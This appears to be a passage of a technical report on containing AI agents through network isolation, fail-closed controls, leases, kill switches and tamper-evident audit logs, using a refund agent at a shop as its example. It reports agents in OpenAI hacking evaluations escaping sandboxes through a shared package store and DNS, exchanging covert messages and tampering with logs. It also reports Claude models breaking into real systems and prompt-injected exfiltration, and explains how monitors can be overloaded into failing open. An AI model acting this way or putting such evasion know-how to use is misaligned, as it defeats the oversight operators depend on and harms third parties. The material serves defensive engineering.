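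Keeping credentials outside the sandbox works in a similar way. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which an audit found 12 API keys in a settings file that the agents' machines loaded at start-up. The new design keeps keys in a separate container beside the agent's, so the agent can make requests that use a key but cannot copy the key. The agent could still misuse a key. If the gateway added the payment key to every request without checking the requests, the agent could pay anyone.

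Isolation has to cover incoming connections as well. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to run sandboxes for training AI agents. In a live check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from listed machines and programs. A similar gap at the shop could let another program request refunds under the agent's identity.

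### A framework for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework applies a similar design to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. Its seven layers cover identity, authorization, sandboxing, the network, the gateway, secrets and runtime detection. It also includes human approvals and spending limits.

The agent can reach only the gateway, the AI model and the service that looks up network names. It has no route to the Kubernetes API server, which handles all changes to the cluster. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the necessary credentials and make the changes.

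In one worked example, an attacker writes an instruction in a log entry, telling any agent that reads it to shut down an online checkout. If the agent obeys, the gateway rejects the call because a rule forbids reducing a service to zero running copies. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server rejects the call under its own version of the rule. The repeated rejections also trigger an alert.

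Egress rules for outside services need to use domain names instead of IP addresses, because the addresses change. The managed Kubernetes services from Microsoft and Google support such rules, with some limits. Google allows up to 50 addresses for each name, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second for each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs. Amazon's built-in network rules do not support domain names, so its customers have to add other software or force traffic through a proxy.

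Those limits come from the cloud providers' documentation. The paper reports no measurements of its own of how many attacks the framework stops or how much it slows an agent down. Podala Narasimha's claim that at least two layers address each threat is therefore a judgement about the design. The paper proposes experiments to test it, including attacks on each layer alone and on all of them together.

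### Why "no internet access" is weaker than it sounds

When operators say a sandbox has no internet access, they usually mean that the sandbox cannot connect to the internet directly. It may still be able to reach another service that can.

A package store is a common example. It supplies sandboxes with software libraries and often downloads them from the internet on request, so it has a connection that the sandboxes lack. If sandboxes can also write to the store, agents that are supposed to be isolated can use it to send each other messages. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warns in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that instructions left in a shared package cache have changed what other agents did (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green expects that email, Slack and shared documents could affect personal agents in the same way.

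Name lookup is an easily overlooked way out of the network because almost every program uses it. A lookup service translates a name such as example.com into a numeric address. If it doesn't know the address, it queries other servers on the internet, so the query leaves the network even when a firewall blocks the address that comes back. Podala Narasimha's sample egress policy has this gap because it limits the outside addresses the agent can connect to but lets it look up any name. The shop could avoid the problem by giving the agent the gateway's fixed address and no lookup service.

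Data can also leak through approved destinations. Claude Cowork's egress rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because it needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the transfer because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now rejects requests from the virtual machine unless they carry the session token issued to that machine.

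Anthropic concludes that an approved destination is a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available there. The rules in *Caging the Agents* let research agents reach GitHub and operations agents reach Slack. These rules block unknown servers, but an agent could presumably still post data to the wrong account on either service. A list of approved destinations would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp from secretly copying emails either, since it did so by adding an extra recipient to ordinary emails.

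The filter itself may also have flaws. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR found a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product, that could let data leave despite a list of approved destinations. At Anthropic, too, the weak component was a proxy the company had written itself, while the standard virtual machines and system filters held. The shop should probably use established components where it can and test its own additions most thoroughly.

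### Mapping and testing indirect routes

The shop can look for indirect routes by drawing a map of its services:

1. List everything the sandbox can reach, including name lookup, the package store, the model's provider and the cloud's metadata service, which tells a machine about itself and may give it credentials.
2. For each service, find out what it can reach in turn. Draw an arrow from one service to another if the first can make the second fetch, send or store something.
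3. Follow the arrows outwards. Any path from the sandbox to the internet that misses the gateway is a way around the controls. Any service that two sandboxes can both write to and read from is a possible channel between them.
4. Remove each such path or narrow it. A fixed, read-only set of reviewed packages can replace a store that downloads on request, for example.
5. From inside the sandbox, try to reach test addresses that should be out of reach. Check that each attempt fails and that the firewall records it.
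6. In a test environment, turn off one layer at a time and confirm that the next one still blocks the attempt.
7. Repeat the tests before important runs and after every change to the network.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, supports much of this approach. It recommends blocking outbound traffic by default, approving both names and addresses, closing off internal networks that the agent doesn't need, and logging all connections.

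The first step can expose contradictions in a design. For example, *Caging the Agents* lets its security-audit agents reach the metadata service, which might give them the kind of credentials that the design otherwise keeps from agents. Amazon's egress rules block access to this service.

The fifth step matters because a setting that looks correct may do nothing. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as blocking outgoing traffic, and all six could reach the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the block, while the standard version accepted the label without installing it. The software now rejects the label unless it also installs the block. A separate test checks outgoing access from inside the sandbox before the service grades an agent's work.

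Podala Narasimha proposes a version of the sixth step in which testers disable the upper layers and check whether a lower layer prevents the harm on its own. Without such a test, a layer that never worked could go unnoticed as long as the layer above it kept working.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

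OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, so passing a test does not prove that isolation will hold. OpenAI's technical report concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough if programs can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running. It required every program in the affected research environment to run in a micro-VM and at first denied all outgoing traffic from the micro-VMs. It also deleted private links to a service that provides web pages, blocked new entry points from the internet, and removed the package store from the environment.

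The longer-term plan extends these restrictions across OpenAI's research clusters. Programs may connect only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is also closing other paths through shared services and cloud systems. High-risk programs may not reach the internet even indirectly. If they need web content, they can get stored copies from a service. Other research programs may use the same service to fetch live pages, but only case by case.

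Two layers enforce the restrictions on high-risk programs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a program or a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening a new path. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. It has also added detection for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual traffic volumes, and is building tools to halt evaluations quickly.

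OpenAI regularly tests the isolation by having its own models attack it. These tests cover configurations and supporting services as well as individual programs, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to create a gap. The company plans to make the attacks more autonomous and eventually continuous.

The plan is meant to leave few or no paths out of a cluster even if an attacker takes over all of it. That goal makes sense after this incident, but OpenAI has published no measurements of how well the new layers work. According to Green, about a month after announcing the changes, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used name lookup to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI caught the agent, but evidently had not yet closed every indirect route.

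### An open connection at Anthropic's evaluation partner

Anthropic's case was different because the isolation was missing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

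All three involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. Anthropic told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude did not have to defeat any isolation, and much of the time it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

Even a strong sandbox needs to be checked to make sure it is closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to run hacking evaluations in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the AI model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation.

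The model should also look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real runs start. It first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt takes place under close human supervision, without an internet connection and preferably inside a second sandbox. This could find faults that a fixed checklist would miss.

Anthropic also advises testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the first is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and may lead the model to conclude that a real system is simulated.

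Two of Anthropic's broader defences mostly predate the incidents. In a security drive that began in April 2026, the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These measures limit what a compromised program can reach inside Anthropic, but they could not protect an environment that another company ran. Anthropic acknowledges that the drive missed evaluations, especially those by third parties. Its later review also found that some of its own sandboxes had faulty settings, which models had used without compromising any outside systems.

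### Isolation or better-behaved agents?

These incidents have intensified a disagreement about how much to rely on isolation rather than on the agent's own conduct. Podala Narasimha argues that "the model is not a security boundary", so every control must work even when an attacker directs the agent. Anthropic similarly recommends limiting the environment first and shaping the model's behaviour second.

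In an Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task with a harmful step hidden in it. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but these came from the user. A firewall that blocked the address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

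A more robust model does not remove the problem. In a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code also misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

However, an agent's conduct can greatly affect how often it tests its limits. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

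A hundredfold reduction may still be too little for an operator with many agents. If one run in ten involved such an attempt before the reduction, one in a thousand would afterward. That would still be about 141 attempts over 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic searched. The hundredfold figure also comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on one evaluation, so it may not apply elsewhere.

An agent's conduct matters most when its task requires network access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for one of its hacking tests, and some took unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the connection. Blocking the connection would have prevented those actions, but it would also have ruled out that kind of test.

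OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's behavior directly. The company paused internal use of the model, which was built for long tasks, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

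CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It discusses an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The refund agent presents a similar problem because it must be able to request refunds, and a firewall can't distinguish deserved refunds from undeserved ones. The shop should use isolation to block any access the agent never needs, such as an open internet connection. To prevent misuse of the remaining access, the shop has to depend on the policy engine, the supervisor and the model's conduct.

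### What isolation costs

Isolation can break legitimate work. Yan and colleagues ran the official solutions to 500 programming tasks, and 11 received a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked. A training system could therefore reward or penalise the same code depending on its network settings. Podala Narasimha notes that blocking outgoing traffic by default also breaks tools that fetch documentation.

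Network isolation can add only a small delay. Amazon's rules for incoming and outgoing traffic increased the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. However, those sandboxes are containers that share a kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the containers can withstand a malicious program on the same machine. Running each sandbox in its own micro-VM would require either direct use of a physical server or support for running one virtual machine inside another.

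Anthropic found that full virtual machines caused practical problems. At first, all of Claude Cowork ran inside one, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Customers' security software could not inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but this does not replace live monitoring.

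Isolation can also make an agent easier to use. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many were no longer reading them carefully. When the company added a sandbox that blocked network access by default, requests fell by 84% because the agent could do more within fixed limits.

The burden of network isolation depends on the agent's job. The coding agents in *Permission Denied* had a list of 205 approved domains, and someone ought to review the functions each domain offers. The refund agent needs only the gateway, which can also pass its requests to the AI model. The main drawback is that the agent depends on that single route and cannot issue even a £5 refund when the gateway is down.

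## What should happen when a control cannot be reached?

The monitor, the approval service and the log collector can become unreachable too, and the shop has to decide in advance what the gateway does when that happens. It can fail open, letting unchecked actions through, or fail closed, blocking every action it cannot check.

### What 99.9% availability leaves unchecked

Suppose the monitor is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the agent makes a million calls at a steady rate over that month, about 1,000 are made while the monitor is down. A gateway that fails open lets those calls through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them.

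Failing open seems to add little risk when outages are random. If 50 of the million calls were fraudulent, on average only 0.05 would coincide with an outage. But an attacker who can cause an outage can choose which calls go unchecked, and could send all 50 in the same few minutes. The monitor's average availability is therefore little help in estimating the risk from such an attacker.

When a system fails closed, the same outage stops work, and each component that a call depends on adds downtime. If a refund depends on five components that fail independently, each with 99.9% availability, all five are working only 99.5% of the time. About 5,000 of the million calls would be stopped, and the shop would be unable to issue refunds for about 3.6 hours a month.

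Running a second copy of the monitor makes it less likely that none can be reached. If the two copies failed independently, both would be down for only about one call in a million. However, Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, a guide to a policy checker for Kubernetes, warns that copies often share a machine, a network switch or a power supply. An attacker could also overwhelm both copies with a flood of requests.

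### Reading a file and paying a refund

The right choice depends on how much harm one unchecked action can do and whether anyone can undo it. For the shop, a sensible set of rules might look like this:

| Component out of reach | Agent looks up the public returns policy | Agent requests a £4,800 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The lookup fails, because the agent has no other route. | The refund waits, because only the gateway holds the payment key. |
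| Monitor | The lookup goes ahead, and the monitor reviews it later. | The refund waits. |
| Approval service | The lookup goes ahead, because it needs no approval. | The refund waits. Silence never counts as approval. |
| Log collector | The lookup goes ahead, and the gateway stores the record until the collector returns. | The refund waits until a collector confirms that it has the record. |

When a control cannot be reached, the rules for what an AI system may still do should depend on the possible harm, not the type of operation. Reading a file of customers' addresses can be riskier than issuing a refund, because nobody can undo a leak, whereas a shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund.

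The gateway can also keep working under tighter limits. While the monitor is down, the gateway might allow refunds of up to £50 and no more than 20 an hour. An attacker who kept the monitor offline for an hour could take at most £1,000. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends this kind of partial operation, but says agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

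### What common software does by default

Before Kubernetes carries out a change, it can send the request to an outside checking program called an admission webhook. The operator chooses whether a failed check blocks the request, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The proxy Envoy offers a similar choice when it asks an outside service to authorise a request, and Envoy's *External Authorization* gives the time limit for an answer.

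AI guardrails have such settings too. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers a service that screens prompts and responses. Anthropic describes Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. For logging, HashiCorp's *Audit devices* covers Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, and Kubernetes' *Auditing* covers the records that Kubernetes sends to an outside collector.

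| Control | Default when the control fails | Default time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Blocks the request | 10 seconds |
| Gatekeeper, version 3.17 | Allows the request; a later audit looks for violations | 3 seconds in the example configuration |
| Envoy external authorization | Blocks the request | 200 milliseconds |
| Google Cloud Model Armor integration | Continues without screening | Not stated |
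| Anthropic server review in auto mode | Denies an action that receives no verdict | Not stated |
| HashiCorp Vault audit log | Answers no requests if no enabled log can record them | None; requests can hang |
| Kubernetes audit records sent to a collector | Continues, and drops records if its buffer overflows | Not applicable |

Gatekeeper runs as a Kubernetes admission webhook but reverses the Kubernetes default for what happens when a webhook cannot be reached, so an operator who knows only that default would expect the wrong behaviour. Gatekeeper's later audit suits configuration errors, because an administrator can still correct them. It would suit refunds less well, because the money would already have been paid out.

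Google's integration also skips screening in any region where Model Armor is unavailable, so an organisation could turn the guardrail on and never receive its protection there. Claude Code has a fallback for a similar case. If the server does not review a session at all, Claude Code itself sends the actions to a classifier model.

An answer that arrives after the time limit counts as a failed check. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took at least 1.1 seconds, so a monitor built on a language model would probably exceed Envoy's 200-millisecond limit every time. If the operator had also set Envoy to fail open, every request would go through even though the monitor was running constantly.

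A flaw in Envoy shows why attackers look for fail-open settings. According to an advisory on GitHub, clients could make the authorization check fail and so bypass it wherever the operator had chosen that setting. Envoy's developers fixed the flaw in four release lines, according to the vulnerability database Vulners.

Failing open can still be reasonable for a component that only prepares a request. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends it for webhooks that modify requests, as long as a later check validates the result. At the shop, a program that adds a reference number to each refund could fail open if the policy engine still checked the final call.

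Operators can also watch for failed checks. Envoy counts the requests it allowed because a check failed, and Kubernetes counts requests that a webhook refused separately from those blocked because the webhook failed. A sudden rise in these failures could be the first sign of an attack.

### When failing closed blocks the repair

A control that fails closed can prevent its own recovery. Gatekeeper's guide describes a Kubernetes cluster that loses every machine. Adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot run without one.

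iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* recounts a similar outage at the software company Jetstack. An automatic repair replaced the machines that ran a webhook's servers. The webhook failed closed, so Kubernetes rejected every change, including the changes needed for recovery.

With Gatekeeper, an administrator can break the loop by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes does not send changes to that configuration through webhooks. Anyone else with permission to delete the configuration can also turn off the check this way. The shop could require two people to use its own emergency override, limit how long the override lasts and send an alert each time it is used.

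Vault's documentation recommends at least two audit logs, since a request can succeed if one of them records it. But if a write to either log hangs instead of failing, all requests hang. A second log on an unreliable network could therefore block requests that would have succeeded with only one log.

### Overloading a guardrail

An attacker may only need to slow the monitor down. The Five Eyes guidance warns of "sponge" attacks, which use up a system's computing power, memory or calls to outside services. Suppose the monitor can check 20 calls a second and a manipulated agent sends 25. After 40 seconds, 200 calls are waiting and a new call has to wait ten seconds. If the time limit is ten seconds, calls then start to time out, and a gateway that fails open lets them through unchecked.

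Slow rules have the same effect. Styra, which supports the policy engine OPA, warns that inefficient rules can use so much processor time that OPA misses the webhook's deadline. An attacker who found a request that was slow to evaluate could presumably cause a timeout deliberately.

People can become overloaded too, as the simulated approver did in Kodathala and colleagues' tests. If an exhausted supervisor clicks "approve" without reading, the control has in effect failed open, even though the approval service is working.

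A flood of records can also cause a log to lose some of them. By default, Kubernetes sends its outside collector at most 4,000 records a second on average (ten batches of up to 400). At 5,000 records a second, the 10,000-record buffer would overflow in about ten seconds. Kubernetes also has a strict mode that rejects a request if it cannot record the request's arrival.

The shop can limit each agent's calls before they reach the monitor. With 50 copies of the agent, a cap of 24 calls a minute for each would keep the total within the monitor's capacity of 20 calls a second. The gateway should also cap the length of each request, because a few very long conversations could take as much work to check as many short ones.

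### Permission that expires

A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. If an attacker cuts the connection, or the controller that sends the command has crashed, the agent carries on. With a lease, the agent may act only while it holds a short-lived permission that the controller keeps renewing, so it must stop soon after the renewals stop.

1. The controller signs a lease for one copy of the agent, valid for 35 seconds, and sends it to the gateway.
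2. Every ten seconds, the controller checks that nobody has ordered a stop and that the monitor and log collector are responding. If so, it sends a new lease. This regular message is called a heartbeat.
3. Before releasing a call, the gateway checks the signature and uses its own clock to check that the lease is still valid.
4. If the renewals stop, the lease expires and the gateway releases no more calls. The host machine monitors the same lease and shuts down the agent's virtual machine.

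With these settings, the agent can act for another 25 to 35 seconds after the controller goes silent. The gateway and the host have to enforce the lease, because an agent that controlled its own lease could ignore the expiry. Without the checks in step 2, a controller that sent renewals on a timer would keep a runaway agent working.

| | Stop command | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop when everything works | Usually the time to deliver one message | Up to 35 seconds after the last renewal |
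| An attacker blocks the connection | The agent continues. | The agent stops. |
| The controller crashes | The agent continues. | The agent stops. |
| A short network fault | No effect | Work may stop unnecessarily. |
| A forged message | A false stop halts the agent. | A false renewal keeps it running. |

The shop should use a stop command for speed and a lease in case the command never arrives. The lease need not cause many unnecessary stops. If the network lost 1% of renewals at random, three in a row would fail about once in a million, or roughly once every 116 days for each copy. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true interval would probably be shorter.

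Neither method reverses a payment that the gateway has already released. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency therefore recommends combining kill switches with rollback, which restores the last known safe state.

### How long a revoked permission keeps working

Access tokens also expire, but often too slowly to be relied on to stop an agent. Suppose the shop revokes a one-hour token just after issuing it, and the agent uses it ten times a second. If the gateway checks only the token's signature and expiry, the agent can make another 36,000 calls before it expires. If each were a £499 refund, which needs no approval, the shop could lose almost £18 million.

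| Token lifetime | Most calls after the decision | Renewals a day for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 1,440 |

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay but make the agents more dependent on the server that issues the tokens. With one-minute tokens, an outage of more than a minute would stop every copy.

The issuer can also push a revocation signal to the gateway, which then rejects the token before it expires. If the signal took two seconds, the agent could make only 20 more calls. If the signal never arrived, the token would work until it expired, so the shop still needs short token lifetimes. With a five-minute token, the agent could make at most 3,000 calls after a lost signal.

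Stored permission decisions, like those the attacker exploited in the Five Eyes scheduling scenario, can add further delay because the gateway may keep releasing calls after the policy changes. The guidance recommends checking identity and permission at a central decision point for every request. This removes most of the delay, but every call then depends on the decision point being available.

Claude Code had a revocation delay of this kind. In versions before 2.1.251, a running session stayed in auto mode until it ended, even if an administrator turned the mode off for the organisation. Sessions now leave auto mode when the new setting reaches them, so the remaining delay is the time the setting takes to arrive.

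A rate limit reduces the damage whatever the cause of the delay. If the gateway allowed one refund a minute, the one-hour token could authorise at most 60 refunds, worth just under £30,000.

### The stop command as a target

An attacker can block a stop command to keep an agent running, or forge one to shut down the shop's refunds. A forged stop on the busiest shopping day would be sabotage, even though the safety layer worked correctly. The Five Eyes guidance recommends cryptographic signatures for commands, and the shop also has to decide which agents each person's signature can stop. A support supervisor might be able to stop one agent, while only the security team could stop all 50.

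Each signed stop command should name its target and carry a number higher than the last one the gateway accepted, to prevent replay. A number is safer than an expiry time because a wrong clock could make the gateway reject a genuine command. As with emergency policy changes, the shop can let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a delayed one.

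The stop command needs its own channel because the ordinary one may be contributing to the failure. If stop commands waited in the same queue as refund requests, a flood of requests would delay the stops. A separate connection with its own credentials and reserved capacity avoids this. The agent should have no access to that connection.

Stopping the agent should not depend on the log collector either. Vault's seal command, which cuts off access to the secrets Vault stores, does not go through its audit system, so it can work when the audit log is blocked but leaves no entry there. The shop could keep a separate record of stop commands and write to it after the agent has stopped.

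Automatic stops give attackers a way to sabotage a system without forging anything. The Five Eyes guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. An attacker could plant text that makes the agent misbehave just enough to trigger the restriction. The shop can limit the disruption by letting automatic rules stop only the affected copy of the agent and leaving wider stops to people.

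Regular drills can show whether the command works. Cancel commands can fail, as in Khan's tests, so the shop should measure the time until the last action ends, not just until the gateway acknowledges the command.

### OpenAI's rules for stopping an evaluation

A reliable stop command doesn't help if nobody decides to use it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

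The store became unavailable on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July after adding restrictions, and agents reached the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI has since connected monitors of its models' reasoning and actions to an alert system that is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

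This rule makes the human decision fail closed, so a severe alert stops the run unless responders can show that nothing is wrong. In June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. But even under the new rule, if notification and investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent making ten calls a second could still make 36,000 calls, as many as with the one-hour token.

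The rule also depends on someone responding to the alert. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond "within a short period of time", but has not specified the period. It is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, as well as a protocol that defines who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

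OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But staff had received a warning well before that and let the run continue. Earlier detection would have helped only if staff had acted on it, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the new monitors. The rule's effect will depend on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe, and the company is still developing the criteria for that.

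## How does an audit log reveal that it was altered?

To find out what its agents had done before anyone stopped them, OpenAI needed records that the agents had not changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also tried to tamper with logs and had limited success in faking tool calls. The shop's log would be a target too, because anyone who pushed through a false refund would want to remove the evidence.

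### Preventing changes and detecting them

The shop can make its log tamper-resistant, so that changing it is hard, and tamper-evident, so that a change shows up later.

Write-once storage makes changes harder because it accepts new records but does not overwrite old ones. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, list writable CDs and paper printouts as examples. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A modern equivalent is cloud storage with an object lock, which blocks deletion of or changes to a file before a set date.

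The shop can also have another team run the log collector, so that an administrator who controls the gateway has no account there. Restricting access rights helps too, since the gateway needs permission to add records but not to edit or delete them, and the agent needs no access. In one of Kodathala's live tests, a model tried to delete the audit log, and the gateway refused the call.

None of these measures protects a record before it reaches storage, and the log's owner may still be able to change it. Special hardware can reduce this risk. NoDrop, a logging system that uses a memory-protection feature of Intel processors, saves each record before the computer continues, and is designed to lose none. But Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that NoDrop slowed programs over ten times as much as their own software, Nitro. Nitro only detects changes,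 and they concede that software like it cannot stop an intruder from wiping a log.

### A hash chain over one refund

The simplest way to detect changes is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, "||" joins two values end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. A security chip uses nearly the same formula to record start-up software in a register.

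The table shows the chain for the £4,800 refund. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. In the last column, an administrator has changed record 3 to make it look as if the supervisor approved £48,000.

| Number | Original record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests a £4,800 refund. | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The policy engine requires a person's approval. | b240 | b240 |
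| 3 | The supervisor approves £4,800. | e58d | 19fa |
| 4 | The payment tool pays £4,800. | 03b7 | c46e |

An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. Records 1 and 2 match their stored hashes, but the edited record 3 hashes to 19fa, while the log contains e58d. If the administrator also replaces e58d with 19fa, record 3 passes the check but record 4 fails, because its stored hash, 03b7, depends on e58d.

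Kodathala's gateway numbers its records. It reports the first break it finds and identifies it as a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record or a record that does not match its own hash.

Log records need a canonical form, as approvals do. Brömme points out that the rules for this form must also cover details such as character encoding, timestamps and attachments. Chepuri and Srivastava label each hash with its purpose, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a signed instruction as the hash of a log record.

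The chain alone does not reveal two kinds of change. If the administrator deletes record 4, the remaining three records still form a valid chain. The administrator can also edit record 3 and make the log consistent again by replacing e58d and 03b7 with new hashes, which anyone can compute because the hash function is public.

An auditor who had already saved the hash 03b7 somewhere else would detect both changes. The saved copy is called an anchor if the log's operator cannot change it. But an auditor who had last saved a hash after record 3 would not notice the deletion of record 4.

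### Erasing the key after each record

An operator could protect each log record with a message authentication code. But the machine that writes the log has to hold the secret key, so an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key to rewrite old records.

Forward-secure logging solves this problem by changing the key after every record. Bellare and Yee defined the goal in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method that prevents an intruder from reading earlier records or changing them undetected. Applied to the shop, it works like this:

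1. The gateway and a separate audit machine agree on a secret key, A₁.
2. The gateway writes record 1 and adds it to the hash chain. It uses A₁ to compute an authentication code for the latest hash.
3. The gateway hashes A₁ to get the next key, A₂, and erases A₁.
4. It uses A₂ for record 2, replaces it with A₃, and so on.
5. The audit machine, which kept A₁, can compute all the later keys and check every code.

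Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway after record 3. The intruder finds A₄ but cannot compute A₃ from it, because a hash function is practically impossible to reverse. Without A₃, the intruder cannot produce a valid code for a changed record 3. The intruder can delete the record, but the audit machine will detect that it is missing.

Schneier and Kelsey also require a closing record, after which the machine erases its last key. Without a closing record, an intruder might cut off the end of a log and claim that it had finished earlier. To fake an earlier ending, the intruder would need a key that no longer exists.

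The method cannot protect anything the gateway writes after the break-in, because the intruder then holds the current key. It also depends on the old keys being erased everywhere, including from any backups or saved copies of a virtual machine's memory. The shop itself could keep A₁ and rewrite the entire log, so forward-secure logging does not protect against a dishonest operator.

Logging programs often queue records before processing them, and researchers have shown that an intruder can gain full control of a machine while the records of the break-in are still in the queue. Nitro therefore computes the code inside the operating system's kernel as each event happens, and replaces the key immediately afterward.

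Storing a code for every record takes space, so Nitro combines the codes into a running value. An intruder cannot remove a deleted record's code from this value without the erased key. But if a system also saves earlier running values in readable form, an intruder could delete the latest records and restore an earlier value that matches the shortened log. Zhao and colleagues show that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, fails their security test for this reason. Nitro encrypts the values it saves. An auditor can then use them to find the last point at which the log was intact. With only a single final value, the auditor could tell only that something had changed.

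### Finding one record among a million

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to process every record after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. For the four refund records, the shop would hash each record, then hash the results in pairs:

- left = H(H(record 1) || H(record 2))
- right = H(H(record 3) || H(record 4))
- root = H(left || right)

The root depends on every record, so the shop needs to anchor only the root. Suppose an auditor has the anchored root and wants to confirm that the log contains the supervisor's approval, record 3. The shop supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of record 4 and the hash "left". The auditor uses these to compute "right" and then the root, and checks that the result matches the anchored root.

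Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings take a log from one record to 1,048,576, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier root. If the shop's log grows from four records to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The shop supplies that combined hash, and the auditor checks that the old root and the combined hash together hash to the new root. If they do, the first four records are unchanged. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but a proof for a million records needs at most about 21.

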